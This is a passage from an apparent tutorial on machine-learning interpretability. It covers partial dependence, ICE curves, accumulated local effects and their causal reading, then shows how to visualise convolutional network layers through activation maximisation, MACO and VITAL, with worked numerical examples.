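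When the groups are not obvious, an algorithm can search for them. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger et al., 2023) describes a framework called GADGET, which measures how far the individual effects lie from their average across a grid of values, then looks for the split of the data that reduces this spread the most. For f, a split at x₂ = 0 gives one group with an average slope of 1.8 and another with 0.2, and removes 64% of the variance in the slopes. The second group's average still hides the falling curves, but a further split at x₂ = −1 separates them into a group with an average slope of −0.53. Each split makes the curves more accurate for the rows they describe, but leaves fewer rows per curve and more curves to read.

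*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the same idea to build readable models that apply different additive formulas in different regions. The method can use partial dependence to look for these regions even when inputs are correlated, on the grounds that a genuine interaction will still spread the curves apart. This is a fair response to the risk of missing an interaction, but false alarms remain possible because curves can also spread apart where the model had no training data.

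An interaction in the model may also be noise that the algorithm picked up by chance. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues train the same algorithm on 19 simulated datasets without the interaction, draw the ICE plot for each, and hide the real plot among them. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence at the 5% level that the interaction is real. The real plot stood out clearly in the depression trial, but it was easy to confuse with one of the simulated plots when a neural network predicted wine quality. The test requires 19 extra rounds of training, which is quick for a small model but impractical for a very large one.

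### Combinations that never occur

Among rows with x₁ = 2, x₂ varies around 1.8 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The partial dependence at x₁ = 2 is an average over the x₂ values of all rows, whatever their x₁. These values may include −2, which is about 8.7 of these standard deviations below 1.8. Half of the rows in this average have a negative x₂, which is more than four standard deviations below 1.8. Molnar gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. Its partial dependence at a height of two metres includes predictions for people who weigh less than 50 kilograms.

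Since f is a formula, its value at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2 is as valid as any other. A trained model has learned only from the rows it was given, and its predictions elsewhere depend on the learning algorithm. Compare f with another model:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.9x₁² + x₂²/2

The two models make similar predictions on the data. The variance of the difference is only 4% of the variance of f's predictions, so an algorithm trained on noisy data could learn either model. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, f predicts 0 and g predicts 7.6. Between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, the partial dependence rises by 2 for f and by 5.6 for g. Both curves describe their models correctly, but the data provide little evidence for choosing one over the other.

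Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, show how badly this can distort the plot. They generated 200 rows in which two inputs were almost equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂², then trained a decision tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x₁, the partial dependence was far too high because it included predictions for low x₁ and high x₂, a combination absent from the data, and the tree's predictions there were much too large.

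They repeated the experiment with small neural networks and noisy outcomes, using 50 fresh datasets. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, explaining about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. Yet in many of the 50 runs, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful for understanding the true effects. A high accuracy score on held-out rows therefore doesn't show that the curves are reliable, because the held-out rows are missing the same combinations of input values as the training rows.

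The harm depends on the model. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on data with one empty quadrant, and its ICE curves continued the pattern from the neighbouring regions into it. This was correct in their simulation, but another algorithm could have extrapolated differently.

Marking each row's real value with a dot on its ICE curve helps to reveal the problem. In f, the curves that fall belong to rows with x₂ below −1, and almost all of these rows have a negative x₁. Between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, the falling curves have hardly any dots, so there they show the formula's output for inputs that rarely occur in the data. The same problem appears in the wine model, where the predicted quality of a white wine rises with its pH on average. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted quality falls at first and rises later, but the rising part has no dots.

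### Three answers for one input

One way to avoid impossible combinations is to average only over rows that have roughly the chosen value of x₁. Apley and Zhu call the plot of this conditional average an M plot, short for "marginal plot", a name that some software confusingly uses for partial dependence plots. For f, the conditional average is

E[f | x₁] = x₁ + 1.305x₁² + 0.095

which rises by 7.22 between 0 and 2. The same figure comes from following a typical row, which moves from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, where f is 0, to x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.8, where f is 7.22.

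Accumulated local effects (ALE), the method that Apley and Zhu propose, also use only nearby rows, but average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The analyst divides the range of x₁ into intervals, takes the rows in each interval, and moves their x₁ from the lower end of the interval to the upper end while leaving their other inputs alone. The average change in the prediction is the local effect. Adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve:

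ALE(x₁) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f̂(zₖ, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f̂(zₖ₋₁, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)]

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k, the inner sum covers the nₖ rows in that interval, and the outer sum covers all intervals up to x₁. The analyst then shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

For f, we can split the range of x₁ from 0 to 2 into four intervals of width 0.5. In the first, a typical row has x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.225, so the slope is 1.225 and the prediction rises by 0.61. It rises by 0.84, 1.06 and 1.29 in the next three, and the four rises add up to 3.8. As the intervals narrow, the sum approaches the integral of the average slope, 1 + 0.9x₁, which is also 3.8.

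| Average | Curve for f, apart from a constant | Change from 0 to 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁ | 2 | How does the average prediction change if x₁ changes in every row and x₂ stays as it is? |
| ALE | x₁ + 0.45x₁² | 3.8 | How does the prediction respond to small changes in x₁ among rows that have about that value, added up along the range? |
| Conditional average | x₁ + 1.305x₁² | 7.22 | How do predictions differ between rows with x₁ = 0 and rows with x₁ = 2? |

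The gap of 3.42 between the last two figures comes from x₂, which rises from 0 to 1.8 along with x₁ and has its own effect on the prediction. Friedman preferred the marginal average because it excludes such associations between inputs. In Apley and Zhu's decision tree example, the M plots for the two inputs looked almost the same, although one true effect was a straight line and the other a parabola. A conditional average describes how predictions differ between groups but doesn't reliably show which input causes the difference.

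The gap between 2 and 3.8 comes from the interaction. Partial dependence uses the average slope over all rows, which is 1. ALE uses the average slope near each value of x₁, and x₂ tends to be large when x₁ is large. Without the interaction, the two curves would agree exactly, no matter how strong the correlation is.

### What ALE improves and what it leaves unsolved

In Apley and Zhu's simulations with nearly equal inputs, the ALE curves came close to the true effects in all 50 runs of the neural network. They also compared the methods on a neural network trained on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. One input, the temperature as it feels to a person, is closely related to the actual temperature and the month. In the partial dependence plot, predicted rentals keep rising with this input, even beyond 40 degrees Celsius. The ALE curve peaks at about 26 degrees and then falls.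 Apley and Zhu trust the ALE curve because it fits common sense. That is reasonable, but the simulations are stronger evidence because the true effect on rentals is unknown.

ALE is also faster than partial dependence. An ALE curve needs two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence curve needs one prediction per row for each grid value. With 100 intervals or grid values, Apley and Zhu computed each bicycle curve in less than a second with ALE and about five seconds with partial dependence. Plots for pairs of inputs took less than a second with ALE and about eight minutes with partial dependence.

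However, each interval contains few rows. With 1,250 rows and 100 intervals, each local effect averages 12 or 13 rows, and errors carry over to every later point on the curve. Heiß and colleagues found ALE particularly sensitive to sample size for this reason. Wider intervals contain more rows but blur the curve and move each row further from its real value. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals with equal numbers of rows. It applies ALE to a Cox model, a standard model of the time until an event such as death, and plots each input's contribution to the logarithm of the relative risk.

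ALE needs neighbouring values to move between, so the analyst first has to put the categories of an unordered input, such as occupation, in order. The order chosen can affect the curve.

ALE plots for pairs of inputs usually show only the interaction, with the separate effects of the two inputs removed. This makes the interaction easy to measure but also easy to misread. In the bicycle data, the interaction between hour and weather around midnight rises as the weather gets worse, which could be mistaken for a prediction of more rentals in bad weather. When Apley and Zhu add the separate effects back in, predicted rentals fall with worse weather at every hour, and fall most during the rush hour.

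Like partial dependence, accumulated local effects (ALE) are averages and can hide opposite effects. For the model x₁x₂ with independent inputs, both curves are flat. With correlated inputs, the partial dependence curve stays flat and the ALE curve is a parabola. Apley and Zhu say it is unclear which curve is more meaningful, and advise against reading either without the plot for the two inputs together.

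ALE avoids the empty corners, but its curve still depends on which model the algorithm found. The models f and g make nearly the same predictions on the data, yet between 0 and 2 the ALE curve rises by 3.8 for f and by 5.6 for g. When x₁ and x₂ almost always move together, the data contain little evidence about what happens when only one of them moves, and ALE cannot supply that evidence. An analyst interested in the real effect can train several models and check whether their curves agree.

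### When partial dependence is still the right choice

Some questions are about the model itself, including its behaviour on unusual inputs. A bank may want to know what its model would predict for applicants with low incomes and low debts, even if few have applied so far, because the model will make a prediction for any who apply later. ALE leaves these combinations out by design, so an ALE plot cannot reveal a strange prediction there. Partial dependence includes these combinations, and the ICE curves show where they are.

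Correlations can also change after training. If x₁ and x₂ rose together only because of a company's old pricing policy, a new policy may end the correlation. Rows such as x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2 would then occur, and the model's predictions for them would matter.

Partial dependence is also easier to describe. The figure of 2 for f is the average result of one imaginary experiment on one set of rows. The ALE figure of 3.8 adds up steps computed on different rows, from those near x₁ = 0 to those near x₁ = 2, so it does not describe any fixed group. Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the result of moving one input across its whole range while the others stay fixed, since no data support such a move over most of the range.

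It is sensible to draw both the partial dependence curve and the ALE curve. If they agree, correlation is probably not distorting the plot. If they differ, the ICE curves and their dots can help show whether the difference comes from an interaction or from predictions in empty regions. When it comes from empty regions and the aim is to learn about the real world, the ALE curve is safer to report.

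### Importance scores based on the curve

Molnar describes a score, proposed by Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy in 2018, that turns a partial dependence curve into a single number. For a numerical input, it is the standard deviation of the curve's values:

I = √[ (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (PD(xₖ) − mean PD)² ]

where x₁ to x_K are here the K distinct values of the input. For a categorical input, it is the difference between the highest and lowest value, divided by four. A flat curve scores zero.

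In a large sample from f, the score is about 1 for x₁ and 0.71 for x₂. Removing the interaction term would change neither score, so the scores cannot reflect the interaction. For the model x₁x₂, both inputs would score zero, although they alone determine the prediction. The score also gives each distinct value of an input the same weight, so a value that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times.

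Other scores capture interactions but can mislead when inputs are correlated. Permutation importance shuffles one input across the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling creates the same impossible combinations as partial dependence. A conditional version avoids these combinations by shuffling only among similar rows, but it makes correlated inputs look unimportant. In f, only 19% of the variance of x₁ remains once x₂ is fixed, so conditional shuffling changes x₁ little.

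In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025), who also introduced ALE, build an importance score from local effects. They add up the effects along many separate paths through the data and measure how much the resulting curves vary. Because they don't average the effects first, opposite effects do not cancel. Comparing this total score with the score of the averaged curve shows how strongly an input interacts with others. In their experiments, the score ranked inputs much as established methods did when correlations were mild, and more reliably when correlations were strong. The advantage was clearest for models that predicted poorly outside the data.

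### Reading the curve as cause and effect

Partial dependence has the same formula as a well-known method for estimating causes from observational data. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that it matches Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | x_S, x_C] p(x_C) dx_C

The left side is the average outcome Y if someone intervened to set the input to x_S for everyone. Replacing E[Y | x_S, x_C] on the right side with the model's prediction gives the partial dependence.

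The match holds only if the model's predictions are close to the real average outcomes and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that none of the other inputs be a consequence of the chosen input, and that together they block every path by which a common cause could link the chosen input to the outcome. Including more inputs does not always help, because some inputs open such a path.

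Suppose f describes the real outcome perfectly. If x₂ influences x₁ and there are no hidden common causes, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 changes the average outcome by 2, which matches the partial dependence. If x₁ influences x₂ instead, raising x₁ also raises x₂, and the total change is 7.22. The data are identical in both cases, so only knowledge of how x₁ and x₂ arise can show which figure is correct. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) makes the general point that observational data alone can neither confirm nor refute the back-door criterion.

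When x₁ does influence x₂, the partial dependence still describes a direct effect, the part that does not pass through x₂. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves this and proposes a total dependence plot, which lets the other inputs respond to the change. For f, this plot would rise by 7.22. To draw it, the analyst has to supply a causal model of the inputs. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, shows that ALE curves also add up direct effects, under assumptions about how the inputs are related.

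Zhao and Hastie apply the causal interpretation to the Boston house prices. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these inputs block all common causes. In three models, the partial dependence of price on nitrogen oxide concentration is fairly flat up to about 0.67 on the dataset's scale and then drops. They do not claim that pollution causes the drop, because an unmeasured difference between the areas could also explain it.

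Distance from the city's employment centres is a harder case, because it may affect crime and other inputs. Prices in the raw data rise with distance. With the other inputs held fixed, a random forest's predictions fall with distance, mainly very close to the centre. Zhao and Hastie interpret this as a preference for short commutes that the drawbacks of city districts normally hide. Both patterns can be true, because the raw data show the total effect of distance, while the curves show its direct effect.

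Accurate models can disagree about a direct effect. Zhao and Hastie fitted three models to the fuel economy of 398 cars. The partial dependence on acceleration was small in all three, but the models disagreed on its direction. This is a good reason to fit more than one model before drawing a causal conclusion.

Mistaking an effect in the model for a real one can be dangerous. Zhao and Hastie describe a model trained on hospital records that learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A partial dependence plot would correctly show the lower predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects patients might send them home.

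In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate partial dependence plots, ICE curves and other methods on 1,189 heart disease records. They warn clinical researchers to treat the results as associations that the model learned, not as causes. They trained their random forest without a separate test set because their purpose was to teach the methods. Their plots explain that forest, but a researcher who wanted to learn about heart disease from them would first need evidence that the forest predicts well for new patients.

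## Producing a visualisation of a layer

How much access to the network a layer visualisation needs depends on the kind of picture.

| Kind of picture | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| First-layer filters | The weights of the first layer |
| Activation maps | One image, and the layer's output for it |
| Top dataset examples | A large set of images, and the unit's activation for each |
| Activation maximisation | A starting image, and the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input |

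### Filters, activation maps and dataset examples

A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour of each pixel it covers, so software can draw the weights as a small picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) note in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that these filters often look like pen strokes in a network trained on handwritten digits and like edges in one trained on photographs. Small filters show less, and in the cat and dog classifier each picture would be only three pixels wide.

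Filters in deeper layers are harder to draw because their inputs are channels instead of colours. A three-by-three filter that reads the 32 channels of the classifier's first layer has 288 weights, none of which corresponds to a colour. In 2008, Lee and colleagues drew a deeper unit as the sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by the weight connecting it to that unit. Erhan and colleagues object that this ignores the activation functions between the layers, and that keeping only the strongest connections can give a misleading picture.

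*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduces a tool that shows a network's activation maps for live webcam video. The network had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. Its fifth convolutional layer produces 256 maps of 13 by 13 cells, which fit on one screen. A user can move an object around or cover part of it and watch which maps change. One channel responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, whatever their size, pose or lighting, although none of the classes is "face".

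A 13 by 13 map is much coarser than the 227 by 227 input image, so *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) enlarges the map to the size of the image, blurs it and keeps only the areas above a threshold. It then crops the image to the largest remaining area and darkens the rest. The threshold determines how much of the image stays visible, so a reader needs to know its value. Fully connected layers have no spatial arrangement, so their activations cannot form a map.

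To learn what a unit responds to in general, an analyst can run a dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most. Many researchers look at the top nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, warn that these may show only one of several things that activate the unit. In the webcam network, for example, the top nine images for one channel all showed dogs' faces, but the channel's live map showed that it also responded to flowers on a blanket.

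Objects that often appear together cause another problem. If the top images all contain a dog and a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, they don't show whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or the combination. An analyst who can construct new images isn't limited to what the dataset contains.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues turned the search for such an image into an optimisation problem, which they called activation maximisation:

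x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The constant ρ fixes this length, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. The solution x* is the image the analyst looks at.

The usual way to search is gradient ascent. The analyst starts with an image, often random noise, and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

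x ← x + η ∂h/∂x

The step size η is a small number that the analyst chooses. The weights stay frozen throughout.

For example, a unit with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and no bias has the activation h = 3x₁ + 4x₂, so its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. We allow only inputs of length 1 and start from (1, 0), where the activation is 3. A step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4), which has a length of 1.36. Dividing by this length gives (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is about 4.04.

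| Step | Input after rescaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| 4 | (0.74, 0.67) | 4.91 |

The search approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5, the highest possible value for an input of length 1. This input is the weights (3, 4) divided by 5, so it is the filter at a different scale. For a first-layer unit, activation maximisation therefore gives the same picture as drawing the filter. It becomes useful in deeper layers, where the weights don't apply directly to pixels and so can't be drawn as an image.

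Without the rescaling, every step would add 2.5 to the activation and the search would never end. With a ReLU, the search can also fail to start. At the starting point (−1, 0), the weighted sum is −3, so the gradient is zero and the search cannot move. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by maximising the weighted sum rather than the output of the activation function.

They tested the method on networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits or on 100,000 small patches of natural images. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average length in the dataset. For each unit they tried nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. Each pattern also activated mainly the unit it came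 from.

Their images had at most 784 pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to classifiers of ordinary photographs, where the pictures were much harder to recognise.

### Choosing what to maximise

The same procedure works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the image. In the table, a[i, j, c] is the activation at position (i, j) in channel c of a layer, and s[k] is the network's raw score for class k.

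| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | a[i, j, c] |
| A channel | The sum of a[i, j, c] over all positions |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | The sum of a[i, j, c]² over all positions and channels |
| A class, before softmax | s[k] |
| A class, after softmax | exp(s[k]) / Σₘ exp(s[m]) |

A neuron responds to only part of the image, so its pattern appears once, in that part. All neurons in a channel share the same filter, so the channel objective tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. There are far fewer channels than neurons, but the classifier Inception V1 still has more than 5,000 across nine layers, according to *Learned Features*.

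An analyst can also minimise an activation, which requires using the value before the ReLU. For one Inception V1 unit, the highest activation comes from a picture of wheels and the lowest from something that seems to have eyes.

The layer objective comes from DeepDream, which Google researchers published in 2015. Squaring the activations gives more weight to channels that are already active. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, a small increase in the first raises the sum of squares three times as much as the same increase in the second. When the starting image is a photograph, the search exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to, so a cloud that slightly resembles a dog gradually comes to look like one. The result depends heavily on the photograph, so it is a poor summary of what the layer computes in general.

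A visualisation of a class can maximise either the class's raw score or its probability. Softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, gives both a score of 2, the probability of "cat" is 0.5. Raising the cat score to 4 increases that probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the dog score to 0. The second change can produce a picture that contains less dog and no more cat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore prefer raw scores, which gave them better pictures.

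Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the trouble with probabilities comes from the optimisation. The gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, and with 1,000 classes the probability starts near 0.001, so the first steps are tiny. Taking the logarithm removes this factor, and they report that it works well.

They argue for the logarithm because raw scores can produce pictures that are not specific to one class. A picture that maximises the score for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the score for "impala", another African antelope. To learn how the network distinguishes the two, an analyst should include both classes in the objective, for example by maximising one score while minimising the other. The raw score is simpler for a general picture of a class.

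### Why the search produces noise

Without further constraints, gradient ascent on a photograph classifier usually produces an image that looks like static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that the network classifies as "bell pepper", although no person would recognise anything in it.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose that changing any one of the cat and dog classifier's 97,200 input values by 0.01 changes a unit's activation by only 0.0001. If every change is in the direction that raises the activation, the effects add up to 9.72. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is hard to see, so the search can reach a high activation without producing anything recognisable. The same arithmetic makes it possible to create adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

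This does not explain why the noise consists mostly of high frequencies, meaning patterns that change from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* points to layers that move their filters by more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the pixels between them under only one. The gradient tends to be larger at the pixels covered twice, which gives it a checkerboard pattern that gradient ascent adds to the image.

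Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another hypothesis. In networks they measured, the first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for those with the highest. The next layer probably gives the weaker high-frequency signals larger weights so that they have an effect. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it favours fine patterns. The two explanations could both be true.

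### The remedies and what each one adds

All the remedies add information about what images should look like. The more they add, the more natural the picture looks, but the harder it is to tell which parts come from the network.

**Frequency penalties** directly discourage fine patterns. The analyst maximises h(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the weight of the penalty R(x), which might be the total variation, a sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Both methods assume that neighbouring pixels are alike, which is true of most photographs. But they also weaken real edges, so the picture for a unit that responds to thin stripes may show something smoother.

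Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other constraints. The first shrinks all pixel values slightly at each step, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. The second sets pixels with small values to zero, and the third does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented each other. For the class "gorilla", one combination produces soft shapes, another fine detail, and another just a few important areas. These images all show the same unit in the same network, so only the settings account for their differences.

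**Random shifts and rotations** favour patterns that still raise the activation when the image changes slightly. Before each step, the software moves, turns or rescales the image a little. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes that small movements don't matter, so if a unit does depend on the exact position or angle of a pattern, its picture will not show that.

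**Learned priors** restrict the search to images that another model can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The analyst adjusts the list h, rather than the pixels, to maximise a(G(h)), the target unit's activation for the generated image. The resulting images have natural colours and show whole objects, whereas older methods often scattered fragments of an object, such as a bell pepper, across the image.

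The generator adds what it has learned about photographs, so its pictures may include details that have no effect on the unit. But the network still influences the pictures. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the generator's pictures had swapped colours too. A programmer could use such a picture to notice a colour bug that does not show up in the accuracy score.

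*DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, as its prior. It looks for a text prompt whose image activates chosen neurons in a frozen classifier. Stable Diffusion is a much stronger prior than the earlier generator. A prompt that mentions a dog can produce a convincing dog with grass, a collar and a ball, and the high activation alone does not show which of these caused it.

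**Optimising in the Fourier basis** adjusts the strengths of waves instead of the values of pixels. Any image is a sum of such waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, so the method gives them a larger scale w. It stores a coefficient z for each wave, and the wave's strength in the image is x = wz. If the gradient with respect to x is g, the gradient with respect to z is wg, and a step of size η changes x by ηw²g. For the same g, a wave with a scale of 10 therefore changes 100 times as much as one with a scale of 1. If all the scales were equal, plain gradient ascent would take the same path as it does with pixels.

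Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treat colours similarly, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training photographs. The method therefore adds information about the typical strengths of waves and the typical colour combinations in photographs. Unlike a penalty, this information doesn't change which images have the highest activation, only which of them the search reaches first. Fine patterns can still appear if the gradient keeps strengthening them. The researchers were not certain whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

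Gradient ascent often produces similar pictures from different starting points, even if a unit responds to several kinds of input. To get more varied pictures, the analyst can create several at once and add a **diversity term** that rewards differences between them. *Feature Visualization* measures how strongly each pair of channels responds together in each picture, and penalises pictures whose measurements are similar.

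One unit in that article shows why this is useful. Its ordinary picture has eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit mainly responds to fur. The dataset examples support this, and even include a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, because the term rewards any difference between the pictures, it can also introduce details, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the unit.

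### What the pictures show in GoogLeNet

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied these methods to every channel in the main layers of GoogLeNet (Inception V1), trained on ImageNet. The pictures become more complex with depth, as Molnar describes. *Feature Visualization* sorts them into edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects, and describes each stage as building on the one before. This sequence makes sense because neurons in deeper layers cover a larger area of the image. But the pictures alone don't show which earlier channels a later one uses.

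Some channels do not fit into any category because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call them polysemantic. For example, visualising unit 55 in layer mixed4e with the diversity term produces pictures of cats, foxes and cars, and the dataset examples show the same mixture. An analyst who looked at only one picture and labelled the unit a "cat detector" would be wrong about many of its activations.

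Single units may not be the right thing to visualise. An analyst can also produce an image that maximises any weighted combination of a layer's activations, called a direction. Adding a channel for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" produced a black and white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable pictures too, though at a lower rate than single channels. In 2017, Olah and his colleagues had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

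### MACO and deeper networks

The methods of 2017 worked on GoogLeNet but often failed on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, describes each patch with a list of numbers, and exchanges information between the patches in every layer. They used the Fourier method to make pictures for all 1,000 classes. This method gives broad waves a head start, but that was apparently no longer enough, because the pictures contained far more fine waves than real photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

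Each wave that makes up the image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. The MACO method sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases, which halves the number of values to search. It also reduces the random changes at each step to two, adding noise and cropping the image to about a quarter of its size. People rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects, so the search can still produce recognisable pictures with the magnitudes fixed.

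MACO adds the average spectrum of a photograph. This spectrum would be wrong for a unit that responds to an unusually fine texture. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from this spectrum to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on.

More natural-looking pictures also activated the network less. When the researchers removed the random crops and noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like photographs by both of their measures. The picture with the highest activation is therefore not the one people understand best, and an analyst has to choose how to balance activation and clarity.

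They also tested whether the pictures helped people. The 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to predict which copy would activate a class unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures did better than those who had seen pictures from the older Fourier method. The older pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise together a group of neurons that contributed to a prediction, by maximising the sum of their activations.

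### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for a picture whose activations in several layers of the network are similar to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a hidden unit, they are 50 image patches that activate it strongly.

For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations of the new picture and of the references by size, then compares them in that order. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations for the references are 0, 0, 1 and 5, so the pattern appears clearly in one place. The new picture gives 0, 3, 4 and 5, because the pattern appears three times. The squared differences are 0, 9, 9 and 0, which average 4.5. The search reduces this error by removing the extra copies. Ordinary activation maximisation would keep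 them, since every copy raises the sum.

For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a unit's activation back through the network. Without this weighting, if the reference patches for a unit that responds to animals' ears also contained grass, matching all their activations would put grass in the picture.

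Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on pictures of ImageNet classes. They measured how often the network under study classified its own pictures correctly, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified them correctly. DeepInversion, another method in the comparison, also uses activation statistics but directly maximises the class score as well.

| Network | Method | Classified correctly by the network | Recognised by CLIP |
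|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network and ViT-L-32 a vision transformer. For comparison, CLIP recognised 69.1% of real photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly.

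The figure of 99.9% is weak evidence of the pictures' quality. VITAL makes the activations in late layers resemble those of real images from the class, so the network should assign the picture to that class. In another test, the researchers added 20 images from other classes to the references. The network still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly, but CLIP recognised only 47.3%. The CLIP results are better evidence that the pictures are recognisable, because CLIP was not used to make them.

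In a study, 58 participants rated how well pictures matched a class name and how well pictures of hidden units matched images that activate those units. They also described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. The hidden-unit task favours VITAL, which builds its pictures from images that activate the units. The free descriptions are more convincing because participants had no label or reference image to guide them.

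The gap was smaller when 42 people had to predict which of two partly covered images would activate a unit more. For hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%. The test covered only nine hidden units and four classes. It also had no score for people who saw no visualisations, so it is hard to tell how much any of the methods helped.

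Because VITAL relies on real images, it can separate the meanings of a mixed unit by grouping the reference patches first. For example, one ResNet50 channel responds to both mattresses and racing cars, and VITAL shows them in separate pictures. But VITAL adds more from outside the network than MACO does, and if the references miss something that activates a unit, the picture will probably miss it too. The sorting also ignores where in the image each activation occurs, which helps to explain why VITAL struggles with complex scenes, such as an ambulance, and sometimes gives animals an unrealistic structure.

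VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a picture of a class, and MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds. For a hidden unit, VITAL takes two to three minutes per picture. That is manageable for a few dozen units, but 5,000 channels would take a single machine about a week or more.

### Transformers and learned directions

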